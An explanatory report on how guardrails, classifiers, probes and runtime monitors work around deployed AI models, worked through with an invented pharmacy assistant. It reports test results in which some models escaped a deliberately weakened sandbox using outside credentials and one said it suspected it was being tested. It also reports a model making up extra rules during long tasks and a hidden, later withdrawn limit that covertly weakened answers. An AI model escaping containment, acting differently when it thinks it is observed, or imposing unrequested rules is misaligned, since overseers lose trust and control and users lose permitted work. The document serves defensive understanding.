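# Guardrails and runtime monitors in deployed AI systems: how they work, who runs them and who answers when they fail

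## What surrounds a deployed model, and who is involved

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software, hardware and access rules through which people reach it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. The rest is the deployment infrastructure, most of which is ordinary computing, such as servers, accounts, databases and logs. Some components exist to constrain the model. A guardrail blocks, changes or redirects an input, an output or an action while the system runs. A runtime monitor watches the running system and raises an alert or starts a response, whether or not it can block anything. Companies add both because training alone does not make a model dependable enough for many uses, and because rules specific to one business, such as who may collect which medicine, do not naturally belong in a general-purpose model.

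Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers an AI assistant that answers questions about dosage and approves refills of existing prescriptions. The chain rents the model, which an AI company trained and a cloud company runs on its servers. It also uses a filter, bought from a specialist firm, to score customers' messages and the assistant's answers. Customers send about 10,000 messages a week, and pharmacists on duty handle the cases that the assistant hands over. The chain and its figures are invented, but deployed systems usually have these parts.

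### The path of one request

A customer writes that she has missed two blood pressure tablets, asks whether to take all three tonight, and wants a refill.

Before her text reaches the model, the system checks her account. This check can limit who may use the assistant, which features they get and how many requests they may send. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists identity checks, tiers of access and geographic restrictions among the common measures. The pharmacy chain can allow refills only for prescriptions on the customer's own record. An account's history can also determine how strict the later steps are. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests when they come from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher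 risk.

The software then places a system prompt in front of her message. The chain writes this prompt, which tells the model what its job is, which subjects to leave to a pharmacist and when to ask for confirmation. The chain can change it quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report for an earlier family of models, explains that the company uses the system message to set out when a model operating a computer must ask the user first, partly so that it can update these rules rapidly. Developers train models to rank system prompts above what users and web pages tell them, and the models mostly comply, but the prompt can't stop a model that doesn't follow it.

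The input filter comes next. It is usually a classifier, a smaller automated system that scores text for a defined kind of harm. Engineers either prompt an existing language model to do this or train one. If the score is high, the system may refuse the request, send it to a human, or fall back to a less capable model. Someone also has to decide what happens when the filter breaks down. A system that fails closed stops working until the filter is back, while one that fails open carries on without it. Even failing closed is risky for a pharmacy, since a customer who gets no answer about her tablets may guess.

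While the model writes its reply, it is constrained mostly by its training, which gives it a tendency to refuse certain requests, for example. The surrounding infrastructure can also act at this stage, for instance through a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text. OpenAI runs classifiers of this type on Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, and they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it.

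An output filter checks the finished reply before the customer sees it. It can assess the actual answer, whereas the input filter can only predict what a question will lead to. But it detects only the kinds of problems it is set up to look for. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for running models and agents, lists the risks its guardrails cover: hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence, attempts to manipulate the model, copyrighted material, personal information and a few more. None of these covers a politely worded reply that gives the wrong dose. The nearest entry is "groundedness", which means whether an answer is based on the source material supplied. Microsoft offers that check only as a preview, and only for models, not agents.

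To handle the refill, the model has to act through other software. A model that can do this is an agent, and each such action is a tool call. Here, the model proposes a request to the dispensing system, the surrounding software sends it, and the model reads the result before writing its final reply. Microsoft offers four checkpoints, on the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the output. Not all of them are active by default in every setup. If a deployer gives an agent its own guardrail but doesn't set a check for a particular risk at the tool call, the tool call isn't scanned for that risk.

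Tool calls are also where fixed rules fit best. The dispensing system can reject any refill without a valid prescription, whatever the model has written. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) separates deterministic controls of this sort, such as limits on files, networks and permitted actions, from probabilistic ones such as classifiers. It argues for deterministic controls on the grounds that text which misleads the model cannot override a limit outside the model's reasoning. But these limits also make an agent less useful, because they restrict what it can do.

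The system keeps a log throughout. For an agent, this can include a lot of detail, and Microsoft advertises traces of inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls, outputs, delays and cost. The log determines what anyone can find out afterwards, though it doesn't block anything. The chain must decide what to keep, for how long and who may read it, and because the log includes medical questions, those decisions concern privacy as much as safety.

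Later review of the log can find patterns that no single message reveals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends many queries within an hour about increasingly specific attack techniques, each of which might pass the input filter. At the pharmacy, the pattern might be one account asking for early refills of the same sedative at several branches. The chain can then suspend the account, pass the case to a pharmacist or adjust the filter. People judge ambiguous cases better than automated systems do, at least for now, but they are slow, and the chain cannot get back tablets that a customer collected before the review.

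### Limits in the weights and limits in the infrastructure

The steps above combine what the model has learned with what the surrounding software permits. The Frontier Model Forum groups its members' safeguards in a way that makes the difference between the two easier to see.

Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or skill out of the model. Developers filter the training data, or try to remove particular knowledge afterwards. Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to handle it well, for instance by refusing some requests. Both alter the weights. Detection and intervention covers the classifiers, probes and human reviewers that look for trouble, together with the blocking or escalation that follows. Access control governs who may use the model, which capabilities they can reach, and what the model may touch. These last two belong to the infrastructure.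 (The Forum adds a fifth group, supporting ecosystem measures such as sharing threat information with others, which lies outside any one system.)

Limits in the weights travel with the model, but further training can remove them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's trained refusals, and that removed knowledge can return through modest retraining or a document in the user's message. Limits in the infrastructure survive such retraining if the operator keeps them in place, but they are lost when someone takes the weights and runs them elsewhere. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms that apply while a model runs and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production. He also concluded that this readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.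 The ratings are largely one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the caveat about the deployer hardly depends on them, because whoever runs the filter can switch it off.

Some safeguards depend on both the model and the system around it. The stricter refusals that OpenAI applies to high-risk accounts are a trained behaviour that an account signal turns on. A probe is part of the infrastructure, but it reads the model's internals, so engineers generally have to retrain it for each new version.

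The distinction matters when reading a developer's test results. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber bypass tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bypass, often called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a result that a safeguard was meant to prevent. These figures measure only the trained layer under deliberate attack. The whole product should stop a larger share of attacks, and the figures don't measure how the model behaves with ordinary customers. A deployer who wants to know how its own system will behave needs to test that system.

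Systems with this many layers are fairly new. Websites screened users' posts with word lists and simple classifiers long before chat assistants existed, and the early filters around language models did much the same for prompts and replies. Reusable tools followed. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls check, describes several: NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for specifying a sequence of checks around the model; Llama Guard, a model dedicated to screening; and LlamaFirewall, which detects bypass attempts, checks whether an agent is still pursuing its stated goal, and scans the code it writes. Other tools, such as ShieldAgent, evaluate whole sequences of actions against rules extracted from policy documents. By November 2025, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) described developers as adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards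 in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further step: OpenAI monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. OpenAI still regards the model's training as the main protection against the model misbehaving, and the monitor as an additional layer.

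### Counting a filter's errors

Detection always involves some mistakes. A classifier acts on cases that score above its threshold. Its recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 weekly messages are attempts to get a dangerous quantity of a medicine or someone else's prescription, and the chain has set the threshold at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

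| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. More than two thirds of the flagged messages are still harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common. If the chain lowers the threshold, it might catch six more harmful messages, for a total of 96, but flag 396 more harmless ones, for a total of 594. In practice, the chain would not have this table. It would see the 288 flags, and would learn about the ten misses only if somebody read a sample of the messages that passed.

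A filter can use more than one threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a plain gate, which blocks any input that scores 0.50 or more, with a tiered one. The tiered gate blocks inputs that score 0.90 or more and passes those below 0.30 to the model. For scores in between, the model answers and the filter then scores the answer without seeing the question. Of the 774 test prompts that the model had answered on its own, 79 fell into this middle band, so the second check ran on about a tenth of them. The proportion would differ in a live service with other traffic, but the design lets a deployer limit the second check to doubtful cases.

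Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error but cannot eliminate them for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a computer program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. One direction is simple, because a perfect guard would itself be such an algorithm. A classic result in computer science shows that no such algorithm exists for some policies, such as "Never output a program that would run forever." Under a policy like that, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The theorem does not give an error rate for any actual filter, and software can still enforce some narrow rules exactly, such as a maximum number of tablets per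 refill.

### The parties, and what "responsible" can mean

Six parties have a stake in the pharmacy's assistant. The developer trained the model, and the cloud host runs it on its servers. The deployer, here the pharmacy chain, offers the assistant to customers. The guardrail supplier provides the bought-in filter. The user types the question. The affected third party doesn't use the assistant but can be helped or harmed by its answers, like a father whose daughter asks about his tablets.

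One organisation often fills several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and Microsoft sells both hosting and guardrails. The chain would take on part of the developer's role if it trained the model further on its own data. Ansari treats this "fine-tuner" as a separate role, since such training can weaken the limits in the weights. In its brief on agents, the Frontier Model Forum names developers, deployers, tool suppliers, users, and the outside sites and merchants an agent deals with, and says they share responsibility for security according to what each controls. The list does not include anyone in the father's position, although he is the person most likely to ask who was responsible. That omission is reasonable in guidance on who should secure what.

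His question could mean who caused the harm, who must explain it, or who must pay. Suppose the assistant tells the daughter that three tablets at once are fine, her father takes them, and he ends up in hospital. The model generated the bad advice, the supplier's filter had no category for wrong doses, and the chain chose to let the assistant answer dosage questions without a pharmacist. All three contributed to the harm, and changing any one of them might have prevented it.

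Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what was done, whether or not anyone is owed money. It falls first on the chain, which offered the assistant to customers, even if the decisive fault lay in a component that the chain bought and cannot inspect. The chain may need records and explanations from the host, the supplier and the developer before it can give an honest account.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, follows from statutes, court decisions and contracts, so a party can be liable without having made a mistake, or make one and not be liable. A supplier whose contract caps its payments at a year's fees may owe the father nothing but still owe the chain an explanation of what its filter was built to catch. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues that the theorem ruling out a general guarantee does not reduce individual or institutional responsibility.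 If the chain settles with the father quickly, that resolves the compensation, but he and the next customer who asks may still not know why the assistant told his daughter that three tablets were safe.

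## Choosing what to enforce outside the model

After the father's accident, the pharmacy chain might write two new rules for its assistant. One caps any refill at 60 tablets, and the other forbids dangerous advice about doses. The chain can enforce a rule in the infrastructure, leave it to the model's training, or do both. These two rules need different treatment because a program can check whether a refill exceeds 60 tablets, but to recognise dangerous advice it would need to know which other medicines the father takes, how well his kidneys work and what his daughter will do with the answer.

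The chain also has less control over training. It rents the model, so unless it pays for further training, it can influence the trained behaviour only by choosing another model or rewriting the system prompt. A developer can use either training or enforcement outside the model for every rule. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied heavily on outside enforcement when it sold a single model as two products with different safeguards.

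### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations with the same weights. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra classifiers. Mythos 5 had some of those limits lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic said it split them because the model was skilled at research biology and at finding and exploiting software flaws. A hospital's security team and a criminal may want the same analysis of the same program, so the right response depends on who is asking, and Anthropic's access rules reflect that.

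The classifiers that Anthropic announced at launch covered cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, companies that built their own products on the model received an ordinary response marked as a refusal, with the name of the classifier responsible, and had to set up the fallback themselves.

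Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct and mistaken flags together, so it is not a false positive rate. It also covers all users, and a biologist would have run into the limits far more often than a novelist. In sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. On tests where the classifiers triggered, it scored about as well as Opus 4.8.

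Trusted access removes safeguards one area at a time. The first Mythos 5 customers got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, while a planned programme for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. The developer documentation is less precise and says that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers at all, so a customer with trusted access has reason to ask which ones remain.

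A further safeguard was hidden from users. According to the original system card, as recorded by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models, without a notice or a fallback. The methods included altering the prompt, making small add-on adjustments to the weights, and using "steering vectors", numbers added to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that users could mistake a weakened answer for the model's best. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's apology a day after the launch. Anthropic kept the limit but turned it into a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It explained that a robust visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it (Willison, 2026).

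Since then the scope has mostly narrowed, after widening at first. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July from a suspension of under three weeks, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In August the company let through many more everyday health and educational biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) puts the drop in biology fallbacks at about 85% and says the newer Opus 5 answers the requests still flagged. Fable 5.1, released in September, can look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. By October, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed four areas: offensive cybersecurity techniques, a large share of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, distillation, and a narrow set of frontier development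 tasks. Users could also turn off the automatic switch, in which case a flagged conversation would pause.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1. Opus 4.8 still answers the flagged cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 still answers the biology ones. Organisations can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

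These percentages all come from Anthropic, and they can't meaningfully be multiplied together to update the original 5%, because they use different baselines and cover different products. They also combine changes in what the rules prohibit with changes in how accurately the classifiers apply them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of its coding tool, partly because the company now permits the search for vulnerabilities. A narrower rule produces fewer blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. Which change reduced the blocks may not matter much to customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a model-routing company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

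### What the infrastructure does well

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Anthropic announced the change to its hidden limit within a day. The cybersecurity classifier of July took under three weeks, and the biology classifier took several weeks because staff rewrote the rules for what it should flag, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. Settings and simple rules can therefore change in days, but a classifier that has to learn a new boundary is likely to take longer. The pharmacy chain can lower its cap from 60 tablets to 30 in an afternoon, but adding a filter category for wrong doses would take much longer, and a rushed one could flag many ordinary questions.

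A company can also use infrastructure to apply different rules to different customers without a separate model for each. Anthropic would otherwise have had to train and test one version for the public, one for security teams and one for biologists. In the same way, the pharmacy chain could let its pharmacists, who log in with staff accounts, ask about doses that the assistant won't discuss with customers.

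A separate component is also easier to inspect. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, and anyone with access to both configurations can compare the model's behaviour with a classifier on and off. But this advantage depends on disclosure, because once a supplier has secretly weakened answers, its customers have trouble telling a fault from a deliberate limit. In November, months after Anthropic had withdrawn the hidden limit, users with long machine-learning projects still suspected interference. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's denial. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, attributed some of the complaints to "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being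 useful. He also called the failure to tell users about the original limits a mistake.

An external limit also need not depend on the model's dispositions. The dispensing system rejects a refill of 90 tablets whether the model made a mistake, was misled by a customer or was badly trained. A classifier is less independent, because it is usually a trained model too and has its own blind spots. Anthropic combines training with external checks in its cybersecurity safeguards. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during the conversation and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

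### Four objections

Filters often work with less context than the model has. One that scores only the latest message can't connect the "three tablets" in it to a medicine named ten messages earlier. Anthropic has responded by giving its classifiers more context, and the checks on Fable now cover files, stored memory, connected services and web search results. As a result, a document that the user did not write can trigger a block. Some of the missing context isn't in any text. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash, and a request about that work would look alarming in isolation. Verified access helps because it gives the system information about the person and their purpose. But where the right answer depends on the details of a long conversation, it is still better to train the model to follow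 the rule than to enforce it with a filter.

Filters also block harmless work, sometimes deliberately. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. The company argued that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, and that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal. That defence is fair for a chat assistant but less convincing for an agent halfway through a task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. Wrongly blocked requests can also cost users money, because since at least October Anthropic has charged for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model writes anything. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

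Blocking more is not always the cautious choice, either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that a filter can withhold a warning or a remedy, and that someone should count this possible harm alongside the harm from what gets through. The paper gives no example of a real filter doing this, but at the pharmacy, a filter that blocked all talk of overdoses would also block the daughter's question about whether three tablets are too many.

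The third objection is that anyone who holds the weights can remove the guardrails. This is true, and the only reply is to control who holds them. Customers reach Fable and Mythos through services that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so the split between the two products works as long as nobody steals the weights. A developer that publishes its weights lacks this protection and has to deal with dangerous knowledge before release, which is difficult because further training can also undo refusals. The objection matters little for the pharmacy chain, since its customers have no access to the weights.

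The objection developers should take most seriously is that good filters may hide a badly behaved model. If the output filter catches most of the bad answers, customers won't complain about them, and the developer may not learn how often the model produces them until the filter fails. The remedy is to test the model with the safeguards off as well as on. Anthropic's system card notes for each evaluation whether it used Mythos 5, to show what the model itself can do, or Fable 5, to show what the public gets. For version 5.2, the company also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) that it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A stronger sandbox would have hidden that tendency. However,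 version 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A deployer can run a similar, smaller check by counting what its output filter blocks and treating a rise as evidence about the model.

### Which rules a program can enforce exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint from November 2026, helps explain why the cap of 60 tablets is much easier to enforce than the ban on dangerous advice. In its mathematical model, a generator turns a prompt and some random choices into a finite string of text. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always returns either "block" or "pass". The guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness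 alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

The central theorem is that an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. It assumes a "full" generator, one that can produce every finite string. Given an exact guard, an algorithm can decide whether any string is forbidden by trying prompts and random choices until the generator produces that string, then running the guard on the string and its prompt. The search always ends because the generator is full. If no algorithm can decide the policy, every guard makes infinitely many errors, because a guard with only finitely many could be made exact by adding a list of corrections.

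Many policies about what a program will do are undecidable in this sense. Suppose a rule forbids any program that deletes the pharmacy's patient records. For any program, someone could write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then deletes the records. The new program deletes the records only if the original finishes. A guard that judged all such programs correctly from their text could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. By contrast, a list of banned phrases is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it perfectly.

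A second theorem covers monitors that watch a program's actions and can stop it before the next one. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. Such an algorithm often exists even when none can judge every program correctly from its text. For example, no guard can tell from the text of every program whether it would delete the patient records, but a monitor can stop the deletion command when it arrives. Someone has to list the harmful actions precisely, and the monitor must observe every action and be able to stop each one. Since the monitor keeps a record of earlier actions, it can also add up a customer's refills over a month, so customers can't get around the cap by splitting an order. However, it can't count tablets that a branch hands out through another system.

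Monitors lose this advantage when the text itself causes the harm. They then have to judge the text before it is sent, which is the same problem the guard has. If the father already has the tablets at home, he can act on the text without using the chain's software again, so the monitor has no later action to check.

The theorems apply to full generators, and real models are not full generators because they stop at some maximum length. For any fixed length, an exact guard exists in principle, if only as an enormous table of verdicts, although no single method can construct these guards for every length. The theorems also do not prove that "give no dangerous advice" is undecidable. The paper's result about harmful messages concerns an idealised recipient who, unlike the father or his daughter, carries out any instructions perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. The chain's more basic problem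 with this rule is that nobody has written down exactly which sentences are dangerous for which patients. Until someone does, there is no definite set of outputs for a program to check.

The results also set no minimum for how often a guardrail errs in practice, so they are compatible with filters that are very accurate in ordinary use. For any pattern of use, a finite set of strings covers nearly everything the model is likely to write. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that set never lets a forbidden output through, and a large enough set keeps the rate at which it blocks permitted outputs below any small level chosen in advance. No general method exists, though, for building such a guard for every policy.

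Accuracy in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well a guard resists deliberate attacks, though. In the paper, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the probability that an adversary is using the system, σ is the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that follows. In the pharmacy's example, 100 of 10,000 weekly messages are harmful and the filter misses 10. If every missed message gets a forbidden output, α is 0.01, σ is 0.1 and the expected loss is at least 0.001λ per message, or 10λ a week. If a bypass then spreads and all 100 attempts succeed, the weekly loss rises tenfold, to 100λ. The filter's total errors, including the 198 harmless messages it flags, rise only from 208 to 298, or from about 2.1% to 3.0% of messages, so someone who tracked only overall accuracy might not notice.

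For rules about meaning or effect, the paper recommends stating a tolerated error rate, the kind of use and the adversary it applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. This advice is more useful to the pharmacy chain than the theorems because it gives a filter supplier a requirement to build to and test against. For example, the chain could replace "no dangerous advice" with a limit on the number of wrong doses per 10,000 answers and name a pharmacist to review a sample.

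### Sorting six rules for the pharmacy

| Rule | Where it belongs | Can a program enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| No refill above 60 tablets | Infrastructure | Yes, if every refill goes through the dispensing system |
| Refills only for prescriptions on the customer's own record | Infrastructure | Yes for the account, but not for the person using it |
| No refill until the customer confirms it | Infrastructure | Yes for the confirmation, but not for her understanding of it |
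| No dangerous advice about doses | Both | No |
| Hand over anyone who may have taken an overdose to a pharmacist | Both | No |
| Explain clearly and admit uncertainty | Training and the system prompt | No |

The top three rules depend on facts already in the chain's software. The chain should still mention these rules in the system prompt, or the assistant will promise refills that the dispensing system then rejects.

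For dosage advice, the chain needs a model that is good at the subject and an output filter with the category that its current supplier lacks. It could also make part of the rule exact by having the assistant answer dosage questions only from a list of replies that a pharmacist has approved. A program can then check that nothing else reaches the customer. The assistant might still choose the wrong reply, and it couldn't answer questions that the list doesn't cover.

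Possible overdoses need both layers because a miss could be fatal and customers rarely say "overdose". An input classifier can catch the obvious cases early, and the model may detect a worrying detail later in the conversation. These cases should go to the pharmacist on duty, because a customer who has taken too many tablets needs better help than the assistant can give. Falling back to a less capable model, as Anthropic does, would be a mistake here because that makes sense when the danger lies in what the stronger model can do.

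Filters are a poor fit for the last rule. A classifier could score answers for clarity, but blocking an unclear answer leaves the customer with no answer. The chain can instead set the tone in the system prompt, have a pharmacist read a sample of replies each week, and change models if the replies stay confusing.

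## Building filters on inputs and outputs

The pharmacy chain needs a filter to catch wrong doses. Its current supplier doesn't sell one, so the chain would have to buy one elsewhere or build its own. The available filters differ in what they read, how early they can act and what they cost to run.

### Kinds of filter, from cheap to expensive

Fixed patterns need the least computing power. A pattern is a rule about the characters in a text, such as "a number above 4,000 followed by mg". Ordinary software can check it almost instantly on a customer's message, a finished reply or a tool call, and the same text always gets the same result. The Frontier Model Forum cites CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches model-written code for known insecure patterns. But a pattern matches only the wording, not the meaning. A rule that looks for "overdose" will miss a customer's message that her father "took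 the whole strip", and it will flag a parent's question about how to prevent an overdose.

A probe needs slightly more computation. It reads the activations that the model computes anyway, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it can give a new score after every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. A probe may detect trouble even when the text looks innocent, but the Forum warns that probes can do badly on examples more complex than their training examples. The pharmacy chain can't build a probe because it never receives the activations, so it would have to ask the developer or the cloud host for one.

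A trained classifier is a separate language model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that engineers have trained on labelled examples. It reads the question, the answer or both, and it can score a reply while the model is still writing. Checking each message takes extra computation, and preparing the examples takes time. The examples largely determine what the classifier misses. If they are all about weapons, it won't learn that three blood pressure tablets at once may be too many.

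Prompted language models are generally the most expensive filters to run. The software sends a general-purpose model the text with an instruction, such as "Does this reply recommend more than the maximum daily dose? Answer yes or no." The deployer can write its own policy, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model made for this kind of use. An engineer can set up such a filter in an afternoon and change it by editing a sentence. But checking every message adds cost and delay, particularly if the filter must read a whole reply before the customer gets it. A smaller, cheaper model may be less accurate. Like any filter that judges one exchange at a time, a prompted model also misses harm that shows only across several messages or accounts.

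A prompted model is quick to set up, so the chain could start with one, have a pharmacist correct its labels, and later train a cheaper classifier on the corrected examples.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two generations of trained filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which Anthropic designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team was mainly concerned about universal bypasses, which are single methods that work on nearly every question in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many detailed, correct answers to make such a weapon, so a method that works only once or twice is much less useful to them.

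The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the restricted topics included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted topics included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the rules on permitted topics, the classifier refuses too much.

A language model without refusal training then wrote questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and rephrased these examples for variety, and added automatically generated attacks and harmless queries. It used this data to train one classifier for user inputs and another for model outputs. At every token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, given the part written so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. Because a single high score ends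 a reply, the team gradually shifted the training from using each token's score separately to using the highest score so far.

The pharmacy chain could use the same method for doses. A pharmacist would write the rules, a language model would generate thousands of examples, and the pharmacist would check a sample.

The two best-known results of the 2025 work come from different versions of the system. Testers attacked the first version by hand in a bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by the team's estimate. No report showed all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One appeared to at first, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier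 had flagged the reply. This version was too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The team then expanded the rules on permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It tested this version with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked about 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Three filters made by prompting a larger Claude model were less robust, refused more and used more compute, which is fair evidence that training the classifiers was worth the effort here.

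The 0.38% rise is a rough figure. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, as one would expect.

On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time when the model's own training was the only defence, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both an input and an output classifier. The success rate was low even without classifiers, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

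A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 gave a less favourable result. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal bypass. Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants got immediate grades on their answers and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week. That is reasonable, but the earlier finding that nobody had a universal bypass clearly hadn't settled whether one was possible.

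### Judging the question and the answer together

An output filter that receives only "Yes, that's fine tonight" can't determine whether the reply is dangerous, because only the user's question mentions the three tablets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported attacks that got past the older classifiers because each one judged either the input or the output alone.

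Their remedy is an exchange classifier. It first scores the question, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, taking the question into account each time. The team found that its input classifier worked well in this role without special training. But the new design needed about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, which had used a smaller model to read outputs.

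### Saving money with a cascade

To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues use two classifiers in an arrangement called a cascade. The first needs less computation. It reads every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to the second. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be fairly crude.

If running the second stage on every exchange costs 1, running the first stage on every exchange costs about 0.33, because it is about a third of the size and price. The first stage passes about 10% of traffic to the second, which adds 0.10. The total is 0.43, about 77% of which comes from the first stage. Making the second stage cheaper would therefore save little more, since the total would still be 0.33 if it were free.

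The complete two-stage system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone. The cascade accounted for only part of the saving, because the team had also switched to newer models and more efficient software, and the new second stage alone cost a third as much as the old classifier.

A cascade can lower recall, because the second stage only checks messages that the first stage flags. Suppose the pharmacy's first stage flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly messages for the second stage, including 97 of the 100 harmful ones. The other three harmful messages would reach the assistant however good the second stage was. Cunningham and colleagues set their first-stage threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal attack examples.

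### The probe

Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, the team replaced that classifier with a probe. For token t, the probe's score is

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of activations at that token from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any score z into a probability.

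A single odd token can produce a very high score, so during training the probe works with the average over the last 16 tokens:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

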